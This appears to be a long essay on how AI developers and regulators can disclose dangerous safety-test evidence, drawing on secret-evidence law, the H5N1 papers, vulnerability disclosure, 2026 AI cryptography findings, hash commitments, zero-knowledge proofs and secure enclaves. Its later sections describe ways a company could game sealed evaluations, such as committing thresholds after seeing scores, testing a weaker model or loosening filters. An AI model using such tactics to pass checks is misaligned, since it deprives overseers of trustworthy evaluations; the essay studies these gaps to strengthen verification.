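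A coarse grade would suit AI less well than power plants in one respect. A plant can close a security gap by adding guards, but a model that is good at hacking remains good at it. An agency could deal with this by grading the model together with its safeguards and giving the company time to repair weak safeguards before the grade is published. The agency should probably also use more than two grades.

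### Gists and special advocates

Courts have had to decide how much to tell someone whose liberty depends on secret evidence. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial if it could not deport them. They could appeal to a special tribunal, but the government could present evidence in closed hearings that neither the suspects nor their own lawyers could attend.

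Instead, a special advocate represented the suspect's interests in the closed hearing. This is a lawyer with security clearance who works in roughly the following way:

1. The advocate meets the suspect and hears his side of the story before reading the secret evidence.
2. After reading it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the suspect without the court's permission, and the government can object to a proposed message.
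3. In the closed hearing, the advocate argues that the government should disclose more, and challenges the evidence that stays secret.

In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that special advocates can help a suspect but cannot make up for the government telling him almost nothing about the case against him. He needs allegations specific enough to answer. If the government alleges that he attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without seeing the evidence or learning who supplied it. If it says only that he belongs to an extremist network, he may have nothing to tell his advocate.

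The court applied this test to each detainee separately. The government had accused two of them of raising money for terrorist groups. It had disclosed evidence about the money but not the evidence linking it to terrorism. The court found this unfair because that link was the crucial part of the case. It found the same for two others who had received only general allegations, but rejected the complaints of detainees who had received more specific ones.

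Four months later, in *AF (No 3)*, Britain's highest court applied the rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects without a criminal conviction. It held that the government must disclose enough of the gist of its case for a suspect to instruct his special advocate effectively, even if the secret evidence seems overwhelming. If the government chooses to keep the gist secret, it cannot rely on that evidence. In AF's own case, it withdrew the order rather than disclose the gist.

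This arrangement forces the government to choose between using its evidence and keeping it completely secret. As a result, a restriction may lapse even if the person is dangerous. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges in *AF (No 3)*, thought the European court's decision was wrong and might destroy the system of control orders, but considered himself bound to follow it.

In 2011 more than 50 special advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair. They said that after reading the evidence, they could rarely get permission to ask the person whose interests they represented a useful question, and that they had no practical way to call their own witnesses. They also found it hard to dispute an official's opinion that disclosure would harm national security, because they had no expert of their own to consult. Judges do not require a gist in every case. In 2011 the UK Supreme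 Court decided that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and sued for discrimination had no automatic right to a gist, partly because his liberty was not at stake.

The public's interest in an AI test is much weaker in law than a detainee's interest in his freedom. The position of a company whose model the government has restricted is closer to the detainee's, and the rule in *A v United Kingdom* is a useful standard for what officials should tell it. A company told only that "classified testing found an unacceptable cyber risk" has no specific claim to dispute. If officials also told it that "with safeguards off, the model broke into 24 of 50 simulated company networks," it could reply that its safeguards stop most such attacks, or that the networks were unrealistically weak. Publishing that result would also let outside experts judge whether the restriction made sense.

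An AI agency could also appoint a cleared expert to argue for disclosure. Since 2015, the secret US surveillance court has been able to call on cleared outsiders in a similar way to argue about privacy and civil liberties. Without technical help and the freedom to question developers, the AI expert would face the same problems as Britain's special advocates. In the Protect Democracy case, such an expert could read the seven-page framework and tell the judge which sentences, if any, would help someone attack a computer.

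## What can be told when the evidence is itself dangerous?

A government can declassify a file and a company can give up a trade secret, but nobody owns the fact that a virus can change or that a code has a weakness. Withholding such a fact doesn't prevent others with enough skill from discovering it independently. Release is also permanent. A court can order rivals not to use a leaked trade secret, but a court order won't stop someone who is already planning an attack.

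Evidence that a danger is real can also show people how to cause it. For example, the most convincing way to show that attackers can break into a program is to publish the steps for doing it. The case for sealing evidence therefore gets stronger as the evidence gets better, so alarming claims tend to reach the public with the least support. The STREAM standard deals with this by letting AI developers show hazardous details to a third party instead of publishing them, but somebody still has to choose the third party.

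### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, mostly from birds. Some experts doubted that it could spread easily among mammals. The experiments were important evidence that it could, but the papers describing them also explained how to make such a virus.

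The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both manuscripts before publication. In late 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but remove the data that would let someone repeat the experiments or make the same viruses another way. This advice was unprecedented, according to NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication*. Board members explained in Nature that the details could help a person, group or government that wanted to do harm. Asia Research News' *Comment* reports that they also saw "clear benefits" in alerting the world to the threat and thought the basic results would be enough to do that.

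Some scientists needed more than the basic results to look for the same changes in wild viruses or test vaccines against them. The board wanted a scheme to give them the full text, but nobody managed to set one up in time. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, who would hold the text and what to do about a recipient who passed it on. Export rules generally exempt published research, but they might have required a licence to send the unpublished parts abroad. Journalists might have requested any copies that US agencies held. Countries that supplied virus samples could also have resented having to ask for the results. Many laboratories had a plausible need for the details, and sharing them that widely would probably have led to a leak.

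At a World Health Organization meeting on the papers in February 2012, the researchers presented non-public data and clarified their findings, and they later revised their manuscripts, according to NSABB (2012). One clarification was that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. Press reports had led many people to believe that the virus was both airborne and deadly to the animals. Fouchier could have corrected this without revealing his methods.

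On March 30, 2012, the board reversed its advice, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, that the details could help people who monitor wild viruses, and that preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

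Some on the losing side thought the board had avoided the hard question. Michael Osterholm, a board member, wrote that it had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board still wanted the government to create a controlled-access scheme quickly.

The reversal is only weak evidence that the original advice was wrong. By the second decision, the papers had changed and the board had seen new data. The board had also learned that its preferred arrangement, letting only selected scientists read the methods, did not exist, so members who wanted it had to choose between letting everyone read them and letting no one. The absence of any known misuse since then doesn't settle the matter either, because the board feared a rare catastrophe, and most gambles of that kind appear to turn out well.

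The government also adopted rules for reviewing such research before it begins. Officials can ask for voluntary redactions, classify the work or withdraw its funding. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the scientist Richard Ebright welcomed the early review, because nobody had raised the dangers of the bird-flu studies until just before publication. But he called the lack of independent oversight a very big weakness.

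### Software flaws and deadlines

Security researchers routinely handle dangerous information. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and sets a deadline. The maker writes a fix, called a patch, and users install it. The researcher then publishes the details so others can learn from the mistake and check that the patch works.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they release a patch in time, the team normally waits another 30 days for users to install it before publishing the details. If they don't, the team publishes anyway. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers that have a patch nearly ready.

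Deadlines seem to get software flaws fixed. Google said in 2019 that software makers had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws Project Zero reported. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that publishing a flaw made the software's maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

A seal with an end date is easier to accept because readers will eventually see the evidence. A company that falsely calls a flaw minor risks much more if everyone can check the claim in 90 days than if the details stay secret forever. An end date also stops a company from using the danger as a permanent excuse for not fixing the flaw.

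Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affects and when the deadline expires, but not how the flaw works. The company with the cyber test could do something similar if its model broke into the six networks through real flaws. It could announce the number of flaws and promise to publish the parts of the transcripts that show them once patches were widely installed. It could still withhold the tasks it wanted to reuse.

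AI made this practice harder to follow in 2026 by finding flaws faster than people could fix them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so it could describe only a few, although it published hashes of some of the others. Many widely used programs have only a few volunteer maintainers. A 90-day deadline is reasonable for a maintainer with one serious report, but probably not for one with fifty. But extending every deadline would leave users exposed for longer, while attackers with similar models look for the same flaws.

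Bad reports take up time too. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended its reward scheme in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. Even good findings can take people a long time to check. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened research version of a standard encryption method, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the result. Staged disclosure still works for single flaws. When an AI scan found a way to crash Bitcoin's main software in October, the developers released patches before anyone published the details.

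### Reading rooms for chemical plants

Some evidence stays dangerous for as long as the plant it describes exists. The Clean Air Act requires American plants that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals to analyse their worst possible accident, including how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people live within reach. The EPA planned to put these scenarios online for about 15,000 plants. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search them for the deadliest target.

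Congress restricted access to plants' accident scenarios in August 1999, and a year later the government issued rules for at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors show photo identification and sign in. They may read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country, and for any plant whose worst accident could reach where they live or work. They may take notes but may not photocopy or remove the documents.

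These rules limit how much information each person can see instead of screening who can see it. That makes sense because the complete list is much more dangerous than any one entry, while a resident needs only the few entries for her own area. At ten plants a month, one person would need 1,500 months to copy all 15,000 entries.

Few people seem to use the rooms. Many live hours from the nearest one and probably don't know it exists. Journalists and campaigners have relied more on the other parts of the plants' risk plans, which they can get through freedom of information requests. The EPA also created a service that told people whether an address could be affected by a worst-case accident, which is what most residents would want to know first.

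A reading room would suit only some AI evidence. Visitors could sample ordinary transcripts without being able to copy a whole test that the company wants to reuse. But limiting how much visitors can read offers little protection if a single transcript contains a workable attack.

### The December 2026 cryptography statement

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CNA reported that officials and the companies were repeating an existing government assessment, which three agencies had published on December 2. The NSA also issued a more alarming notice that day. According to The Straits Times' *Do not ignore this*, the NSA described unspecified discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

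The two statements are compatible because the reassuring one rules out very little. It would still be true if the discoveries threatened a few systems now, or nearly all systems in three years. Readers who took it to mean "no threat" misunderstood it.

In a more detailed joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that each company's researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure. These weaknesses do not affect the new American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

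A day later, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Google had also made some progress. None of the three companies had broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They had been talking privately with the government since the summer.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that a discovery threatening encryption was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, but would not name them. The public also did not know what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. The confirmation was not fully independent. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Readers can't tell whether British cryptographers checked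 the mathematics themselves.

The companies' actions were more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, having previously planned to take several years. thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced they would stop using P-256, a common method based on elliptic curves. Changing plans like this is expensive, so the companies probably believe the weaknesses matter. Their decisions do not prove that P-256 is one of the affected algorithms, since a cautious company might replace it anyway.

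Outsiders could check much more when Anthropic found weaknesses that posed less danger:

| Finding | Who relied on the affected system | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| A better attack on HAWK, an experimental digital-signature scheme (July) | Almost nobody | A report on the findings; HAWK's developers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day |
| A theoretical attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards (November 30) | Systems adopting the new standards, though the attack is impractical against them | The papers and proofs, two weeks after outside cryptographers received them |
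| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use (December) | Much of the internet | The existence and general subject of the findings, and advice to upgrade |

The lattice results had an outside check that the December findings lacked. More than 20 cryptographers had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such discoveries and advise on disclosure. CIRG wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take vastly more computation than existing attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. Anyone with the training could check that judgement against the published proofs. CIRG could also review the sealed weaknesses and tell the public whether it agreed that they posed no immediate threat.

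### The cost of a partial secret

Even the harmless lattice papers caused alarm before publication. Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers on November 16, and rumours of a devastating break spread over the following days. One person who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled version of a paper's title, and others had unscrambled it by the next morning. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the launch of CIRG, a group meant to provide calm advice, ironically added to the speculation.

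Critics disagreed about the remedy. Knodel thought commentators should have waited for the disclosure. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had been left to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Anthropic could have reassured them early, without revealing anything about the method, by announcing that the coming papers did not threaten any system in use.

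Publication then led some readers to assume, wrongly, that because the lattice results were harmless, nothing else was going on. Two days later the NSA warned about different discoveries. By the end of the week, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that conflicting warnings had rattled markets and that the government and the AI companies were coordinating their statements. Coordination reduces confusion, but the public also hears fewer independent voices.

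### Does withholding work?

Withholding dangerous evidence protects people only while nobody else makes the same discovery. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often software flaws are rediscovered. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined about 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret, and estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.7% of them a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records to estimate that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year.

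If the rate stays constant, the chance that someone else will find a flaw within 90 days is 1.4% at the lower rate and 5.4% at 20% a year. Over five years, the chance rises to 25% and 67%, respectively. Keeping a flaw secret is therefore fairly safe only for a short time, which is another argument for end dates. AI has probably made both estimates too low. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months, although they have not said whether they found the same ones.

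Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts that people who find a dangerous weakness should disclose it carefully. But *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research, because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such a stake share her view that systems earn trust by surviving open attempts to break them.

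Officials reportedly went further than asking for silence. The NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would not stop Chinese researchers from making the discovery themselves, and it could leave defenders with less warning.

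Sealing the December findings for a while is easier to justify than pausing the research, because defenders can act without knowing how the attack works. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA told operators of these systems to list the cryptography they use, adopt stronger standards, and give priority to built-in software that may be impossible to update later. But an organisation that can't replace everything at once needs to know which algorithms to replace first, and keeping their names secret makes that choice harder.

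Cryptographers have also asked for information about attacks that failed. CIRG wants AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Chris Peikert, a CIRG member, argued before the December warnings that uncertainty about this could lead people to abandon sound systems. Such a list would be mostly harmless, but it could reveal which systems are vulnerable. If a company reported attacking ten systems and named eight that had resisted, everyone would know which two to attack. It could avoid this by naming the systems that resisted without saying how many it had tested.

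The December findings also lack the deadline that makes secrecy about software flaws tolerable. No single patch can fix a mathematical weakness, so every affected system has to switch to different cryptography, and some will take years. Upgrading also doesn't protect encrypted messages that spies have already copied. A fixed 90-day limit would therefore be reckless, but the companies could name the conditions for publication, such as the completion of specified upgrades. They could also ask CIRG to report each year on whether the remaining secrecy was justified.

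## Can a claim be proved without showing the data?

When a company seals evidence, readers usually have to trust the company or someone it allowed to see the evidence. Cryptography can replace part of that trust with a check that anyone can run, although the check cannot show that a safety test was any good. A company can prove that a document existed on a certain date, that a particular model gave a particular answer, or that an agreed program produced a score, while keeping the document, the model or the test secret.

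### Hash commitments

A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work back from the string to the file or find two files with the same string. A company can therefore commit itself to a document without showing it:

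1. It adds a long random string, called padding, to the document.
2. It computes the hash of the two together and publishes it somewhere that outsiders can date, such as a regulator's website.
3. Later it publishes the document and the padding.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches, the document existed on that date and nobody has changed it since.

The padding matters when an outsider could guess the text. Suppose the company with the cyber test committed to the sentence "The danger line is 20" without padding. The test has 50 tasks, so the line can only be a number from 0 to 50. A rival who guessed the wording could quickly hash all 51 versions and see which one matched. If the company added 128 random bits, the rival would have to try more than 10³⁸ possibilities for each version.

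### Committing to the cyber test

Suppose that on March 1 the company publishes 52 hashes: one for each of the 50 tasks, one for the danger line, and one for the rules on the model's tools and number of attempts. Each hash has its own padding, so the company can open one without opening the others. It tests the model on March 10. On March 20 it announces that the model solved six tasks, and opens the danger line and the rules. Readers can then confirm that the company did not raise the line after seeing the score.

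The tasks stay sealed, but an outside reviewer can check that the ones she reads are the ones the company committed to. She could save time by reading only a random sample. If ten of the 50 tasks were unrealistic, a random sample of five would include at least one of them 69% of the time, and a sample of ten would 92% of the time.

A company could still cheat. The hash dates only the document, so the company could run the test secretly in February, see the score of six, and then commit to a line of 20. It could also publish separate commitments to lines of 5, 10, 20 and 40 and open whichever suited the result. Readers would notice only if they knew about all four, so a company should keep its commitments in one numbered public list. The hashes also wouldn't reveal a second test that went badly if the company never committed to it.

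### Anthropic's sealed software flaws

Anthropic has used hash commitments for software flaws it considered too dangerous to describe. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) includes hashes of 15 reports and working attacks. The targets included web browsers, operating systems, a smartphone lock screen and cryptography libraries. The researchers promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. They conceded in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the files "could be empty".

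On July 17 Anthropic still listed all 15 hashes and had not published any of the documents behind them. Most were probably within the deadline, which was August 20 for a flaw reported on the day of the post. But one document concerned a flaw that had become public on the morning of the post, so the danger of disclosure was a weak reason to keep it sealed for three months.

In May Anthropic also started a much larger ledger of hashes. Each entry for a software flaw begins as a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 2,736 entries in September. Of these, 202 were fixed flaws in 113 named projects, so Anthropic had revealed the flaws behind at least 7% of the entries. Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 entries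 on November 2, but its summary didn't include the total number revealed.

Anyone can check an opened entry by downloading the document and computing its hash, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The documents have no random padding, but they probably don't need it because each contains exact times and pages of technical detail that nobody is likely to guess.

The dates are less reliable. Anthropic takes the commitment dates from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders can therefore rely only on the day they first saw the hash. Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger just twice, in bulk.

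Garrity also counted 245 withdrawn entries. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, readers see only the hash and the date, and cannot tell whether the flaw was a false alarm, a duplicate or something more embarrassing. But Anthropic never deletes a hash, so readers can count the withdrawals. Outsiders can also check whether Anthropic meets its disclosure deadlines. In June VulnCheck, the security company that published Garrity's count, found ten flaws that Anthropic had not revealed after 90 days.

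### Zero-knowledge proofs

A hash commitment is useful mainly once someone reveals the committed data. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince others that a statement is true without ever revealing the information behind it.

Suppose Ben is colour-blind and has two balls that look identical to him. Anna says that one is red and the other is green. Ben puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

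*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes how a company can prove which AI model produced an answer. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that a model with that hash produced it, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They proved that the model had produced each answer, then bundled the proofs so that a reader could add up the score. With one more proof, a company could hide the answers too and reveal only the score.

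Making such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, because the computer has to prove that every step of the calculation was correct. The largest language model that South and colleagues timed had only 250,000 parameters, or numerical weights. Proving the calculation for each token, or piece of a word, took 46 minutes, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. At that rate, a 100-token answer would have taken about 77 hours to prove.

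Such proofs now require far less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an existing system called zkLLM on a model with seven billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handled models with up to 13 billion parameters, and *Sable* (2026) handled models with up to 32 billion.

| System | Parameters | Time to make a proof |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token |
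| zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run of the model |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, after a much longer one-off commitment to the weights |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | Roughly 15 to 25 seconds per 1,000 tokens, but it does not hide the weights |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove slightly different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

*Sable* also gives a speed for FlashProve, a system that does keep the weights secret and handles a much larger model. FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter in use. If the model in the cyber test uses 100 billion parameters for each token, and each of its 500 attempts (ten per task) produces 100,000 tokens, one chip could prove all the output in about a month at that speed. The actual time would be longer, because FlashProve's speed applies to texts of about 1,000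 tokens and models do more work per token on longer texts.

In September, *Beyond Training* (2026) described the cost of proofs for frontier models as still orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. That may still be true for long tests like this one, but it already looks out of date for short questions and answers.

For the cyber test, the company would also have to prove that each simulated network responded correctly, because a proof of the model's output does not cover the networks it attacked. South and colleagues noted a similar problem with tests in which a model writes code and the tester has to run it.

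Readers learn very little from a proof that the model solved six of 50 tasks if the tasks are secret, because such a proof is, as South and colleagues put it, "only as useful as the evaluation itself". The company could still publish a hash of the tasks and prove that two models took the same test. Readers would then know that a rise from one success to six was real, even if they couldn't judge how hard the tasks were.

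Companies may eventually be able to prove claims about training too. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step used data the company had committed to. A company could use such a system to support a claim that it left certain dangerous material out of a model's training.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory. It also signs a hash of the software running there, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets people elsewhere check which program will handle their data.

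A company and a tester who do not trust each other can use an enclave in this way:

1. They agree on a program that will run the test, delete everything else and release only the result.
2. They check the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program.
3. The company sends in its model and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and shuts down.

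An enclave is much cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof because the computer runs the model normally, but both sides have to trust the hardware.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a version meant for the public. Their enclave signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a log. People who later use the model can get a similar statement with each answer, confirming that the answer came from the model that was tested.

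They tried it on a compressed version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using 500 questions from each of three standard tests. On one test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51% inside the enclave, and an uncompressed version scored 59% on an ordinary graphics chip. Compression and other differences in set-up probably explain most of the gap, since the compressed model scored about the same outside the enclave.

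The enclave ran on ordinary processors and was slow. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Enclaves can now run on graphics chips, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, with the right settings, protected models run almost as fast on them as unprotected ones.

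OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried enclaves on graphics chips with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and that the test data were five rows of a public biology dataset. The exercise took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organisations could complete the process, but OpenMined acknowledges that neither had real secrets at stake.

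*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an August 2026 pilot in which evaluators tested a Google model without seeing its weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons on weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

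The technical report, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), *Double Blind Evals*, gives no scores, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. It also lists several ways in which the evaluators still had to trust Google:

- **Hidden code.** Each side may hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only simple operations that cannot send data out. Google could not easily adapt all of Gemini's software to this rule, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect.
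- **Unverifiable software.** Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system themselves to confirm that it matched the published source code.
- **Google's own checks.** Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave is most convincing when the model's owner, the cloud company and the chip maker are separate, because they would have to collude to cheat. In this pilot, Google owned the model and was also the cloud company. The evaluators could reduce this problem by hiring a different cloud company, but Google would then have to send the model's weights to a competitor's data centre.

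Physical attacks are a further risk. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated Intel server chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the data centre's operator has. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the questions.

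### Is it the right object?

Arms inspectors have a physical version of this problem. A future treaty might require a country to prove that an object it plans to dismantle is a real nuclear warhead without revealing the warhead's design. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in their 2014 paper, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

The inspector compares the object with a reference warhead by firing neutrons through both. An ordinary neutron image would reveal the design, so the country secretly preloads the detectors with the opposite of the expected image. Suppose every detector should finish at 5,000 counts. If a real warhead lets 1,200 neutrons through to one detector, the country preloads that detector with 3,800 counts. With a real warhead, all the detectors finish at about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank image.

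The country could try to load one set of detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector chooses at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the object. Each round has a 50% chance of pairing the fake with the wrong set, which would spoil the image, so after five rounds the chance of catching it is 97%. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues showed in an experiment with metal cubes that the comparison could work.

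A blank image proves only that the two objects match, so a fake warhead will pass if the reference warhead is an identical fake. Glaser and his colleagues suggested taking the reference from a missile on active duty, since a country is unlikely to defend itself with dummies.

None of the methods in this section can show that the company submitted the right material. A hash identifies a document, but that document may not be the one that mattered. A zero-knowledge proof or an enclave can confirm a model's score, but the company may have submitted a weaker model than the one it sells.

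Checking the model that customers use is the equivalent of taking a warhead from a missile on duty. South and colleagues would let a customer challenge the company to prove that a given answer came from the tested model. Schnabl and colleagues propose signed statements that would prove this for every answer. But neither check covers a more capable model that only the company's staff use. The company could also weaken the filters around the tested model without changing its weights, so a hash of the weights would stay the same.

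### Has AI weakened these tools?

All of these methods except the warhead protocol depend on cryptography, so the weaknesses that AI found in 2026 could undermine them. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme that Anthropic published does not affect them, because none of them uses HAWK. The December weaknesses are harder to assess, because the companies have not named the algorithms.

Hash commitments are probably safe. The post-quantum standards that Anthropic and OpenAI described as unaffected rely on hash functions from the SHA-3 family, as does Anthropic's ledger.

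South and colleagues and zkLLM both use zero-knowledge proof systems that depend on elliptic curves. If someone broke the elliptic-curve cryptography, a company could forge a proof of a score that its model never achieved. Other systems rely only on hash functions and would avoid this danger.

Intel's enclaves sign their attestations with P-256, the elliptic-curve method that Google and Mozilla plan to drop. If P-256 is one of the affected algorithms, an attacker could eventually pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave and read whatever people sent to it. Test results already in a dated public log would still be useful as evidence, as long as nobody could forge the signatures when the results were published.

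## Can publishing how a decision was made replace publishing the evidence?

A cryptographic proof that a model solved six of 50 tasks would not explain why the company released it. The company could keep its evidence sealed and instead publish a decision record, an account of how it made the decision. The record would cover the question, who decided, the thresholds, the kinds of evidence, any dissent and the outcome. The argument that such a record can replace the evidence has four premises:

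1. The public needs to judge whether someone made a decision well, not to make it again.
2. Decision-makers can publish how they decided without publishing the evidence.
3. Bad decisions usually show in how people made them.
4. Someone can check that the published account is true.

The idea comes from debates about government secrecy. Democracies want some policies that work only in secret, such as undercover policing, but citizens cannot approve the details of a secret without learning them. Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) follows the political theorist Dennis Thompson in treating this as a conflict within democracy. Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a secret can be acceptable if the decision to keep it is public. Citizens can then debate whether the police should use undercover officers, and under what rules, without learning the officers'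 names.

Thompson asked when secrecy is legitimate, but someone could agree that the tasks in the cyber test should stay secret and still doubt that the model did badly on them. To replace the evidence, a decision record has to reduce that doubt too.

### Does the public need to make the decision again?

Few people could understand the transcripts of 500 simulated attacks, and most people accept the decisions of courts and regulators without repeating their work. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska gives a stronger reason for accepting decisions this way. She argues that a democratic law's authority cannot depend on each citizen approving its content, because the law also binds people who disagree with it. Citizens authorise a power to decide within limits, and they can do that without knowing the details of each decision. Her argument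 requires that citizens have set those limits and that someone can hold officials to account, and it covers only secrets that the public knows exist.

It is hard to hold officials to account when they publish only how they made a decision. The Blog of the APA (2026) raises the objection that people cannot hold officials to account without knowing what they are doing and why. Mokrosinska replies that officials can disclose the details later or show them to an oversight committee, though she accepts that late disclosure offers little chance to put things right.

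Her defence fits elected governments much better than AI companies, which voters have not authorised to take risks on the public's behalf. California's legislature did allow companies to redact their safety documents, but it let them set their own danger thresholds.

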